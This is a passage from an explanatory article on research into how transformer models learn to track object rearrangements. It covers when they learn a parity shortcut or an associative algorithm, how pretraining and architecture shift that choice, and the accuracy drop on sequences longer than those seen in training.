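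To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues replaced some of a model's internal values with values from another sequence and tested which layers contained the parity. Models that used the shortcut had attention heads that concentrated on odd rearrangements. In one such model for three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd rearrangements at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative model. Li and colleagues note that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but do not prove that a model follows it exactly.

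Models that used the shortcut learned the parity of the whole sequence first and the exact order of the objects later, while associative models learned both together. Associative models also usually converged sooner and tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. The team could tell which algorithm a model used from its errors after 10,000 training steps.

Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when pretrained and the parity shortcut when not. The two families differ in how they encode position, how they arrange attention and the MLP, and whether the embedding and the readout share weights, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. Even with everything else fixed, changing the order of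 the training examples could change which algorithm a model learned.

Prior training could override these tendencies. Models first trained to predict parity later used the shortcut, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative algorithm. Models first trained to predict the next symbol in artificial documents, where some symbols tended to occur together, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on documents of random symbols had no such effect. In these experiments, architecture affected how likely a model was to learn each algorithm but did not determine which one it learned.

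Both algorithms were nearly perfect up to about the training length, but their accuracy then fell steeply. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that on S5, transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length, and that Mamba, an architecture that updates an internal state step by step, does so to a lesser extent. The problem also affects much larger models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models, including closed frontier ones, on four levels of difficulty. None reliably solved the third level, which covers problems of the same mathematical type as rearranging three objects, but not those of the same type as rearranging five.
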